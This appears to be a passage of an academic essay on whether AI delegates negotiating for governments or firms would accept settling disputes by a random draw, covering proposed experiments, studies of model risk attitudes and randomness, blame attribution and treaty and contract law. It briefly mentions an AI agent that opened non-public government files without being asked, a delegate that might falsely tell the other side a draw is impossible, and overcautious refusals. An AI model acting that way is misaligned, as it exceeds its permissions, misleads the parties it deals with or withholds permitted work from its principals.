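A few changes to Pan and colleagues' design would test this directly. The agents would dispute a single item, with the same payoffs and odds as in the shrine dispute, and both would know all the figures. Either agent could concede, or the two could agree on a binding draw at any odds. If they failed to agree within the turn limit, a simulated fight would decide who got the item.

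An agent may reject a draw just to get better odds, so each negotiation should end with a 60% draw as a final offer that neither side can change. An agent that rejects it gets the same gamble minus 20. In a control version, the final offer would be that B takes the item and pays A 60, which gives both sides the same average payoffs as the draw but involves no chance. The wording should also vary, since people accepted "a random device" more readily than a coin toss.

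An experiment should vary whether the user is present while keeping the user's words the same. Some agents would get a fixed text in their prompts. Others would get the same text from a live user who adds nothing, and in some runs this user would also read the whole negotiation and have to consent. The experiment should include runs with a user on one side and on both.

The researchers would separately vary the blame for losing a draw by having an audience deduct 0, 25 or 75 from the losing principal's payoff. The agents would know the amount in advance. Both sides still do better by accepting the 60% draw when the deduction is 25, but they do better by fighting when it is 75.

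| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents refuse the draw but accept the payment, with no user and no deduction | Aversion to chance in the model |
| Refusals rise when a user is present, although the text and the deduction stay the same | A response to the user's presence |
| Refusals rise only when the deduction reaches 75 | An accurate count of the principal's blame |
| Refusals already rise at a deduction of 25 | An exaggerated estimate of blame |
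| Agents refuse both the draw and the payment | General overcaution |

The researchers could also check the transcripts to see whether an agent tells the other side that a draw is impossible when its instructions allow one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 negotiations in each condition, twice as many as Pan and colleagues ran for each model in each game.

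Simulated users would be enough to test whether a model reacts to someone's presence, but not to learn what a real minister would do when her delegate asks her to approve a random draw. A second round should have people play the minister and a human audience decide how much to deduct after learning how the dispute ended.

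## Do language models have attitudes to chance of their own?

The language model inside A's delegate already has tendencies from its training before the minister writes any instructions. These could make the delegate more or less willing than she is to accept a draw. If governments build their delegates on the same few models, the same tendencies would appear on both sides of many disputes.

### Choosing between gambles

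*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) argues that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. It also examines whether models value lotteries as expected-utility theory predicts. A model that values lotteries this way should refuse the 60% draw only if it rates losing by lot as worse than losing by war.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on a narrower set of choices. Each model picked between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average. One choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk averse, but the degree varied with the company that had built them. The models also rejected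 investments that were plainly worse than another on the list.

For A, the 60% draw has the same standard deviation as the fight (49) and a higher average, so a model that treated the shrine like an investment would take the draw however risk averse it was. Risk aversion would matter more if a payment were also possible. A could then keep the shrine and pay B 50, leaving A with a certain 50. A very risk-averse delegate might prefer that to a draw worth 60 on average, and a principal who did not mind risk would be 10 worse off on average.

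The models' preferences were less stable than this suggests. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third, clearly worse option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. The ranking mostly stayed the same, so these effects should change a decision only when two options are nearly equal. A 41% draw is barely better for A than fighting, so the order of the options in a prompt might affect which one a model chooses, but at 60% the order should make no difference. Buchanan and Foster also made each model answer immediately with a single letter, and a delegate that reasons first might choose differently.

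Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found a strong tendency to take risks in the two models it tested, Llama and OLMo. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models keep a stable attitude across tasks as different as steering a drone through wind and choosing investments. Attitudes to risk seem to vary from model to model, and probably with the test.

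It is harder to say whether safety training makes models more cautious. Buchanan and Foster compared finished models, which cannot show what any one stage of training contributed. They did show that further training can set a risk attitude, by fine-tuning an open model towards chosen levels of risk tolerance and finding that its choices closely matched the targets. A government could in principle do the same with its delegate, but that would not settle how the delegate responds to draws, for the same reason that Ellis and Huang's lotteries could not.

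### Coin tosses between patients

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models a problem much like Keren and Teigen's kidney case. Two patients need the same kidney and have the same prospects, but patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The models could choose patient A, choose patient B or decide randomly. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

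The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. In an earlier study that used the same scenario, 67.6% of people chose patient A, 3.2% chose patient B, and the other 29% or so preferred to decide randomly. The models and people held patient B about equally responsible for B's behaviour, but the models thought it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). Turning on extended reasoning slightly increased the share of random choices, from 81.5% to 88.0%.

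Keren and Teigen's students were much less willing to accept "a coin toss" than "a random device". Hosseini and colleagues tried a similar change of wording with five of their models.

| Wording of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79% |
| Leave it to chance | 78% |
| Flip a coin | 74% |
| Decline to choose | 59% |

Mentioning a coin lowered the share choosing the draw by 5 or 6 percentage points among models and by 37 among students. Hosseini and colleagues did not ask for separate ratings of a coin toss's fairness and appropriateness, so we don't know whether models would call it fair but inappropriate. If they did find it inappropriate, that rarely stopped them from choosing it.

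The last row of the table suggests another motive, a reluctance to pick between two people. Models often took the third option even when it meant making no choice at all, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took it every time, whatever the option was. Hosseini and colleagues see a stable commitment to fair procedure, and the models usually did appeal to fairness in their written reasoning. But I suspect that this reluctance explains much of the preference, and a developer might well encourage it by training models to avoid discrimination. The preference also weakened when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, with random choices falling from 83% to 64%.

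An earlier study found nearly the opposite. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) offered models a coin flip between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models rarely chose the coin flip, and people chose it more often. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the patients differed. They suggest that models treat being younger or having more dependents as a legitimate reason to choose a patient, but reject past behaviour as a reason, so they have no basis for choosing when the patients differ only in that. This is plausible, although the two studies also used mostly different models, and the newer ones may simply be more willing to randomise.

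If the explanation is right, models are like the people in Elster's account, who resort to a lottery only when they run out of reasons. The parties to a real dispute seldom run out of reasons. A and B would each have a history of worship at the shrine, and a model acting as arbitrator would probably find one history more convincing. A delegate's task is different because it already has a side and needs terms that the other side will accept. The models in both kidney studies, like Keren and Teigen's students, also lost nothing by naming a patient.

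Training can make a model more willing to flip a coin. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions in which people could either pick a patient or flip a coin. The models had never chosen the coin before training and often did afterwards, but usually not in the cases where people had. In more than 60% of the cases where the models flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin. A ministry that trained a delegate on examples of acceptable draws could likewise end up with one that offers draws when it should hold out.

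### Taking turns

Two sides that meet repeatedly can share an indivisible prize without drawing lots if they take turns. Researchers study this with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose each player gets 3 points for meeting at their own favourite place, 2 for meeting at the other's and nothing if they miss each other. Taking turns gives each player 2.5 points a round on average, and so does letting a shared coin toss pick the place each time.

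The players do much worse if they randomise separately. In that equilibrium, each goes to their favourite place 60% of the time, so they miss each other in 52% of rounds and get an average payoff of only 1.2 each. Chance helps here only if both players can see the result and act on it.

People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did not. It mostly stuck to its preferred option and did poorly with a partner that alternated. This may reflect a failure to adapt to the pattern rather than an aversion to sharing.

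Some later models coordinated better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination over repeated rounds, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. However, two agents that always meet at A's favourite place are perfectly coordinated, so high coordination does not show that agents took turns. Talking did not reliably help either. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that Llama 4 agents playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better when they could not communicate.

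That is a small reason to doubt the theory of Kalai and colleagues, who expected players to settle on the same draw if they could talk first. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the finding may already be out of date. The delegates would also need to coordinate only once, on the odds of a single draw, and either could propose a figure.

### Who tosses the coin?

A model that agrees to a draw may still be unable to run one fairly. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can often work out a coin's odds from data, but produce biased results when they generate their own tosses at given odds.

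*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence of how poorly language models sample at random. In one evaluation, the best model passed fewer than a third of the randomness tests in a suite from NIST, the American standards agency, while Python's random number generators passed more than 87%. In another, 11 models produced samples from 15 probability distributions in separate requests, and 10 of the models failed on every distribution. Using larger models or changing the sampling settings did not remove the problem.

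The bias can also depend on the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models gave nearly even coin tosses in one language but strongly favoured one answer in another. When models picked whole numbers between −10 and 10, most of them favoured 3 and 7, with or without a minus sign.

Such habits could spoil the envelope draw that Kalai and colleagues suggest. Each side seals a 1 or a 2, and A wins if the numbers match. Suppose both delegates run on a model that picks 1 in 80% of cases. A then wins with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, instead of the agreed 50%. If B learns of the habit, for example by running the same model itself, it can always seal a 2 and win 80% of the time. A can protect itself by using a truly random number.

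Several remedies try to make the model's own tosses fairer. *Flipping Against All Odds* adapts rejection sampling, a standard technique that proposes results and keeps or discards each one, with chances set so that the kept results have the intended odds. The study describes this procedure to the model in ordinary language and tests the approach on four models. *Mutual Debiasing* proposes a method based on comparing two seeds.

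John von Neumann's much older trick is to toss twice. Heads followed by tails counts as heads, and tails followed by heads counts as tails. Any other result means starting again, so a model that always answers heads would never finish. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, each mixed result has a 16% chance, so the final answer is fair. But this works only if the tosses are independent, and a model that sees its earlier answers may adjust the later ones. The review cites evidence that GPT-4 did this when rolling dice, which made the totals look even but meant the rolls were not independent.

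Two governments would not need any of this, because their delegates could call an ordinary random number generator, or officials from both sides could watch someone draw a ball from a drum. The agreement only has to name a source of randomness that neither side can influence or predict. The danger is greater in small automated deals, where two agents might agree to "flip for it" and let one of them announce the result.

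### Models as national leaders

In the kidney studies, models allocated something between strangers. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put models in a position closer to the minister's. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

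No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, one of which was to cease military activity and propose a ceasefire. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Drawing lots was not on the list. It would have suited one scenario well, because two states were competing for mineral deposits and, under the rules, whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything.

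The models often wrote about reputation. Claude referred to credibility about nine times a game, Gemini about seven and GPT-5.2 about four. In one passage, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked on it. The prompts strongly encouraged this reasoning, although Payne describes it as spontaneous. In one scenario, the leaders read that allies were watching, media coverage was intense and backing down would look weak. In another, they read that defeat would show the world a great power in terminal decline.

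Domestic opinion played a smaller part. One leader's profile described an image-conscious president who had won election by promising vigour, and one scenario involved a threatened coup. But the passages Payne quotes are mostly about rivals, allies and the leader's own legacy, with little about voters. They are therefore better evidence of fear of looking weak abroad than of the blame penalty at home.

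Payne suggests that no model made a concession because training may make it hard for models to give in, or because the models may have believed that any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was bigger. A concession would therefore usually have lost territory. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, without scores, but they could see territory change hands. Unlike a concession, a binding draw would have given each side a chance of winning the whole stake.

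The models showed no sign of a general aversion to chance. Any nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and accidents happened in 86% of games. The models may not have known the exact odds, but each was told when an accident had changed one of its own moves, and they kept making nuclear-level moves. As in Fearon's model, refusing to settle still left the outcome partly to chance.

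GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and won none of those it played against other models. When a deadline made defeat certain unless it acted, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games. Payne hypothesizes that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to use violence, but that the threat of defeat could overcome this reluctance. He could not test this without access to OpenAI's training process. The deadlines also varied with the scenario, so other details of the stories might explain the escalation. If he is right, a delegate with similar training might welcome drawing lots as a way to avoid force, at least until someone told it that losing would be catastrophic.

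These results are suggestive at best, since they come from only 21 games and three models. They agree with earlier work on how much the framing matters. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

### Aversion or imitation?

Suppose Payne added a binding 60% draw to the list of actions, and a model playing the president turned it down on the grounds that "our allies would never respect us again". The model might be averse to draws, or it might be writing what a president would say, because its training text contains many presidents and very few who settled anything by lot.

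Researchers could tell aversion from imitation by keeping the figures the same and changing the model's role. The model might play a president, a company's purchasing agent or an agent with no title. Aversion would be the better explanation if the model refused the draw in every role, and imitation would be if it refused only as president. Models do not always imitate the role they are given, however. Hosseini and colleagues told their models to answer as study participants, and the models still chose a random draw far more often than real participants had.

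If its delegate refuses a draw, A fights and loses 20 on average compared with the draw, whether the delegate was imitating a human role or had an aversion of its own. The cause matters a great deal, however, to what A can do beforehand. A ministry could deal with imitation by rewriting the role, for example by telling the delegate that it is a technical negotiator and that the government has approved draws. An aversion that survived those changes would require further training or a different model. Imitation would make delegates refuse draws in diplomacy but accept them in commerce, while an aversion would affect both.

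I think imitation is the more likely problem. Models readily choose random allocation when they have no side to defend, and when one of two gambles is plainly better, they usually take it. But a government would naturally tell its delegate that it represents a sovereign state, that the shrine is sacred and that the world is watching. These cues resemble those in Payne's prompts, and they could lead the delegate to refuse a draw when neither the minister nor the model's developer intended it to. The ministry could check for this before the talks by offering its delegate the same draw with and without that description.

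## Who is blamed when an AI delegate loses a draw?

Suppose A's AI delegate accepts the 60% draw and A loses the shrine. Voters might blame the minister as much as if she had agreed to the draw herself. They might instead blame the AI system or the company that built it. Or they might blame her more, because she let a machine decide to settle the shrine's fate by chance. The blame penalty gives her a reason to forbid draws only if voters blame her for the loss.

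### When the delegate is a person

Writers on politics have long assumed that leaders can shift blame to others. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) quotes Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others. It also quotes a consultancy that advertises interim executives who make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers start with a clean record.

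They tested the idea on students in Zurich, in groups of four. One student, the decider, divided 20 points worth 3 Swiss francs each. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave 9 each to the decider and a second student, and 1 each to the other two, the receivers. The decider could choose the split or let the second student choose. One receiver could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the others. In separate sessions, the decider could leave the choice to a computerised die instead, and the second student was only a bystander. The die gave the unfair split 40% of the time, which happens to match A's chance of losing the 60% draw.

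| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second student chose it for the decider | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider chose it (die sessions) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die chose it for the decider | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to a second student cut the decider's punishment by about 70%. Receivers still took roughly the same total from the two students, so the blame had shifted to the second student. Handing the choice to the die cut the decider's punishment by only about a third, and total punishment fell by most of that amount because there was nobody else to punish. Deciders seem to have expected some protection from delegating, since only 17% delegated to the second student when receivers could not punish, compared with 56% when they could.

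When the die picked the fair split, receivers took only 0.56 points from the decider, so they had little objection to the die itself. A Michigan court, by contrast, reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin. The cases differ in that the decider was a student in a laboratory who held no office, and the receivers had just got what they wanted.

The die sessions are also an imperfect model of a lost draw. The decider profited from the unfair split and could have guaranteed the fair one, whereas A's minister gains nothing when A loses the shrine and cannot guarantee that A gets it.

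Bartling and Fischbacher offer a measure of responsibility that helps with this difference. Under this measure, people are responsible for a bad outcome in proportion to how much their actions raised its probability, and chance bears no responsibility. It predicted punishment better than theories based on outcomes or intentions did. In the shrine case, if voters expected a war that A had a 40% chance of losing, a minister who accepts the 60% draw has not made losing more likely, so she bears no responsibility for the loss. If voters thought A would win 80% of wars, she is responsible because she has doubled the chance of losing from 20% to 40%. Part of the blame penalty may therefore come from voters who overrate their army. The measure leaves out any anger at the use of a draw, so it probably understates the blame a real minister would face.

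Even a delegate with little power can shield a principal from some blame. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), one player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who had no say in the sale. A fourth player could then cut the first player's earnings. Selling the right for $10 left the intermediary with nothing to share, so the poorer player got nothing, just as if the first player had kept all the money. Yet the average punishment was $4.30 for selling and $5.22 for keeping. The punishers could not cut the intermediary's earnings, so they were not simply punishing the intermediary instead. Coffman concludes that an intermediary distances wrongdoers from the result. However, a third party made no reliable difference in a variant called the Taking Game.

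*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* reports a similar result. Dictators, the players who divide the money in such games, received less punishment when they acted through an intermediary, even if doing so ruled out a fair outcome, and the intermediary received more.

Coffman's intermediary reduced punishment by about 18%, far less than the 70% in Zurich, where the delegate made a real choice. The games differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that a minister avoids more blame by using a delegate with discretion than one that carries out her orders. The person added to the process can also be blamed. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce some of the deciders' unfair splits, and receivers punished both the decider and the spokesperson.

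### When the delegate is a machine

Voters could see an AI delegate as more like the second student, who chose badly and deserves the blame, or more like the die. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. Its 149 participants in Germany each solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decider's earnings by up to 40 units, or €4.

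| Average reward after a wrong answer | Decider's own work | Delegate's work |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a person | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Delegate was an algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 |

People reacted less harshly to failure when the decider had delegated to the algorithm, while delegating to a person made no clear difference. After a correct answer, deciders earned about the same reward whether or not they had delegated.

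The result is fragile, however. The effect for the algorithm only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041) and was only about 3.5 units, or 35 cents, larger than the effect for a human delegate. The effect for the human delegate was not significant, but that does not establish that the two effects differ. A lost draw is also more like the failures in this study, which were honest mistakes at a puzzle, than like the Zurich delegate's choice to be selfish. That difference between the studies may explain why a human delegate protected the principal so little here and so much in Zurich.

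People seem more willing to blame an AI when it chooses a harmful method by itself. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the harm, with average ratings of 68 for the AI and 38 for the user. This gives some support to the idea that a minister protects herself by giving a vague instruction such as "find a settlement that avoids war". But drawing lots is unusual, not criminal like hacking, and the user was a private person with no duty to supervise anything.

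Public officials fare worse. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge followed or overrode advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

The safest reading of the two studies is that the judge kept the blame, although many legal scholars had expected the algorithm to shield a judge who followed it. In the first study, which pooled two samples with about 2,800 respondents, blame for the judge was higher by about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and by about 6% when the judge overrode it. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Respondents did blame the algorithm for bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less.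 The increases in blame for the judge were small and had no effect on willingness to vote for the judge. In a second study with 1,423 people, they were smaller and not statistically significant.

Some respondents thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a duty to decide. One commented that judges "hold the office". This view accounted for about two-thirds of the small increase in blame in the second study, but Ozer and colleagues warn that the estimate is not robust. Although weak, this is the best evidence here that blame might grow when an official hands a decision to a machine.

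*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) helps to distinguish holding someone responsible from punishing them. Participants held selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but punished them no differently. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, participants punished those who had received selfish advice less and those who had been advised to be generous more.

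That last result could work in favour of draws. If the AI recommends a 60% draw and the minister chooses war, a record of the recommendation might make a lost war harder to defend. In the second study by Ozer and colleagues, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm about a third more than respondents with the least trust did. But few respondents had that much trust in experts, and on average the judge who overrode the advice received no more blame than the one who followed it.

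### The power to overrule

Much of the disagreement between these results probably comes from whether the person in charge could still change the outcome. The deciders in Zurich could not reverse the choice once they had delegated, but the judge made the final decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, draws on a model by Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A judge with a veto has both the duty and the ability, whereas a student who has delegated no longer has the ability and may never have had the duty.

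By this reasoning, a minister would take all the blame under the arrangement that Pan and colleagues tested, in which the user must consent to the deal, because she would have seen the odds and agreed. If she gave the delegate full authority beforehand and could not intervene, her position would be closer to that of the Zurich deciders. She could then protect herself from blame only by giving up her veto, which the preference for advisers in *Choose Your Agent* suggests people are reluctant to do. Even that might not protect her, since voters could ask why she gave up the veto over a national shrine.

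The results also depend on how researchers measure blame. In the Zurich study, a receiver had seven points to take away, so each point taken from the delegate left one fewer to take from the decider. Ozer and colleagues let respondents rate each party separately, and many blamed both the judge and the algorithm. Elections are more like the separate ratings, because a voter who blames a software company can still vote against the minister.

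Whether people blame machines more than humans also depends on the situation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites work by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed an automated driver less than the human sharing control of the car when both made an error. But Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones in every situation they tested. In another experiment in the same review, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to similar degrees. It is therefore hard to predict from studies of other machines how much voters would blame an AI delegate, if at all.

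Research on military AI is closer to a minister's position. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) uses three survey experiments to study how a system's autonomy affects how much Americans blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. A survey about the shrine could borrow this approach. Every respondent would learn that A had lost a 60% draw, and the researchers would vary whether the minister agreed to it herself, approved her delegate's recommendation or had no power to stop the delegate. Comparing these versions with ones in which A loses a war at the same odds would show how much of the blame came from the draw.

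The minister must decide whether to permit a draw before anyone is blamed for the result, so her choice depends on how much blame she expects. Ozer and colleagues describe research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. If so, the survey results imply that the judges were too optimistic, at least about the public. A minister with the same belief might permit a draw and later find that using an AI had not protected her from blame.

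### When the maker has to answer

An AI system cannot lose office or forfeit money, so people who want to punish someone must find another target. Feier and colleagues recall that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

Institutions can choose more carefully whom to blame. In October 2026, OpenAI had to answer questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing about an AI agent that had opened non-public government files without being asked to. The case did not involve a draw, and having to answer questions is not the same as taking all the blame. But it shows that a company can be held to account even when its agent acted on its own.

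It would be harder to blame a company for a lost draw. If the minister's mandate allowed draws, the AI's maker could reply that its product had followed instructions. The maker would be more exposed to blame if the mandate didn't mention draws. The minister therefore has a motive to leave draws out of the mandate, while the maker has a motive to insist that she explicitly allow them.

Governments already use outside bodies in this way. Bartling and Fischbacher cite the argument that the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, helps its members by taking the blame for harsh conditions. An AI company might also agree to take the blame for a fee, but it sells to many customers and has a reputation to protect. If it expected to be called before parliaments over lost shrines, it could train its models to refuse draws. The delegate would then refuse because the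 company, rather than the minister, feared blame.

### What each pattern would do to the draw

The effect of delegation is easier to see with a blame penalty smaller than the earlier 50. Suppose each minister would suffer a penalty of 30 for losing a draw she had agreed to in person, and that each delegate gives full weight to any penalty its minister would suffer.

| Where the blame goes | Penalty that reaches each minister | Draws both sides accept |
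|---|---|---|
| Stays with the minister | 30 | 54–62% |
| One-third leaves her, roughly as with the die | 20 | 50–67% |
| Two-thirds leaves her, roughly as with the human delegate | 10 | 45–73% |
| Grows by half | 45 | None |

If the minister still takes the blame for a lost draw, sending an AI doesn't change which draws she can accept. If blame shifts away from her, she can accept more of them. If the blame grows by half, two ministers who could have settled by lot in person can no longer do so through their delegates. The evidence on officials with a veto points to the first case, and the third has the least support.

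Shifting blame to the delegate may help even more than these figures suggest, because they include no penalty for the minister if she loses a war. She would probably take some blame for a lost war, and a delegate that only negotiates could not take it for her. If the delegate took most of the blame for a lost draw, the draw could become the safer choice for her career.

Blame could also fall differently in the two countries. Suppose A's voters blame the AI's maker, so A's minister faces only 10, while B's minister still faces 30. Both sides can then accept any draw that gives A between a 45% and a 62% chance. Agreement is easier than when both ministers faced 30, but A's minister loses some of the bargaining advantage she had from fearing blame, because B can now hold out for a draw that gives A a 45% chance instead of 54%. She might therefore prefer B to think that her voters are unforgiving.

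The effect of extra blame depends on what the voters object to. If they are angry that she let a machine gamble, the anger counts against the draw and the bottom row applies. But they may object to her sending a machine at all, and add 15 to her blame whenever A loses the shrine, whether in a draw or in a war after the machine's talks fail. A loses 40% of the time either way, so the extra blame averages 6 in both cases and cancels out. It is a good reason for her to negotiate in person, but once she has sent the AI, it is no reason to tell it to refuse the 60% draw.

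## Can an AI delegate bind a state, a firm or a group to the result of a draw?

If A's delegate agrees to the 60% draw and A loses, B gets the shrine only if A honours the result. Any legal duty to do so depends on whether someone with the power to commit A agreed to the draw. The rules on who has that power differ for states, companies and groups with no legal form.

### Who can commit a state

Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty on how states make treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state by virtue of their office. An ambassador can settle the wording of a treaty with the host country but needs further authority to consent to it. Other people normally need full powers, a document in which the state names a person to act for it.

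An AI system is not a legal person, so it probably cannot hold full powers. It could negotiate every term of a draw, but a human official would have to sign. A state's foreign minister could sign without reading what her AI delegate had agreed, and her signature would still commit the state.

A's minister might even commit A without signing anything. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 an international court ruled that his statement bound Norway. If A's minister tells B's government that A will accept the draw, B could cite this case to hold A to the result.

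Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The UN's International Law Commission gives examples in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). In 1908 the American minister to Romania signed two conventions without proper authority. He had obtained full powers for one by letting his government think he would sign a different treaty. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorised him. Ratification followed in both cases. A state can also confirm an agreement by acting as if it were valid, as A would if it won the draw and sent guards to take over the shrine.

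Confirming an agreement later does little harm with cheese, but it could ruin a draw. Suppose A's delegate had no authority, and A waits for the result, then confirms the agreement if A wins and disowns it if A loses. If B honours a loss and the two sides fight whenever A disowns the result, A gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 on average. B gets 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 20 it could expect from fighting at the start. B should therefore insist that A confirm the agreement before the draw.

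A provisional signature (*ad referendum*) carries the same risk, because confirmation normally takes effect from the original date. The International Law Commission refused to add a rule that would let a state choose a later date when it confirmed, objecting that the state could then choose in light of what had happened since signing. That choice would be far more valuable to a state that knew who had won the shrine.

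A representative may also exceed their authority. Persia once tried to disown an 1847 treaty, arguing that its representative had accepted an explanatory note without permission. Under Article 47 of the convention, a state cannot escape a treaty because its representative ignored a specific limit, unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand. Suppose A authorises an envoy to sign any draw that gives A at least a 55% chance, and the envoy signs one at 50%. A can disown the agreement only if it had told B about the 55% limit, but then B would have had no reason to offer more than 55%. A can instead keep the limit private and have the official who signs check the odds that the AI has negotiated.

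Important treaties usually need ratification as well as a signature. Ratification was once close to a formality. The sovereign confirmed that the envoy had been properly authorized and then had to accept what the envoy had signed. During the nineteenth century, as the International Law Commission recounts, ratification became a way for parliaments to control governments' treaties. A parliament that dislikes settling disputes by chance can now reject a draw that the minister and her delegate both support.

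The minister cannot safely bypass parliament. Under Article 46, a state can escape a treaty if its consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. France's constitution, for example, requires any treaty that cedes territory to be ratified by a law and accepted by the people who live there. If A has a similar rule, B should wait for the parliamentary vote before relying on the minister's signature.

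### When a company's software agrees to a draw

Suppose two companies both claim an internet domain worth $1 million to each. A lawsuit would cost each of them $200,000, and the first company has a 60% chance of winning it, the same proportions as in the shrine example. A draw that gives the first company a 60% chance is worth $600,000 to it on average, compared with $400,000 for the lawsuit after legal costs.

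If a human employee agrees to a draw, the company must usually honour it if the employee had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the company has told the employee they may do, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority exists when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the employee can agree. For example, a company that appoints someone head of settlements must normally honour that person's ordinary settlements, even if a private memo forbids them. Apparent authority is harder to show for a draw, because heads of settlements do not normally draw lots and the other company may have no good reason to think that this one can.

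The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted in 2024, is a template for national laws on contracts made using software. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no human reviewed what an automated system did to form it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. A surprising result does not change this. Under Article 10, a company cannot excuse breaking a contract by saying it used an automated system.

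UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, so the model law does not make an AI delegate a legal agent. It also leaves ordinary agency law in place. If an employee used the delegate on the company's behalf, a court might still have to decide whether that employee could commit the company to a draw.

Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, poses the greatest danger to a draw. It lets a company stop the other side from relying on an action by the company's system if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. The rarer draws are, the more convincingly a company that lost the domain could argue that nobody expects negotiating software to draw lots and that the other side must have realised this.

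The companies can prevent the dispute by agreeing in advance that their systems may settle by a draw, since Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. They could also name a public source of random numbers. Under Article 6, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms depend on data that changes. Neither step would help in a country whose gambling laws made the draw unenforceable, because the model law does not override other grounds for refusing to enforce a contract.

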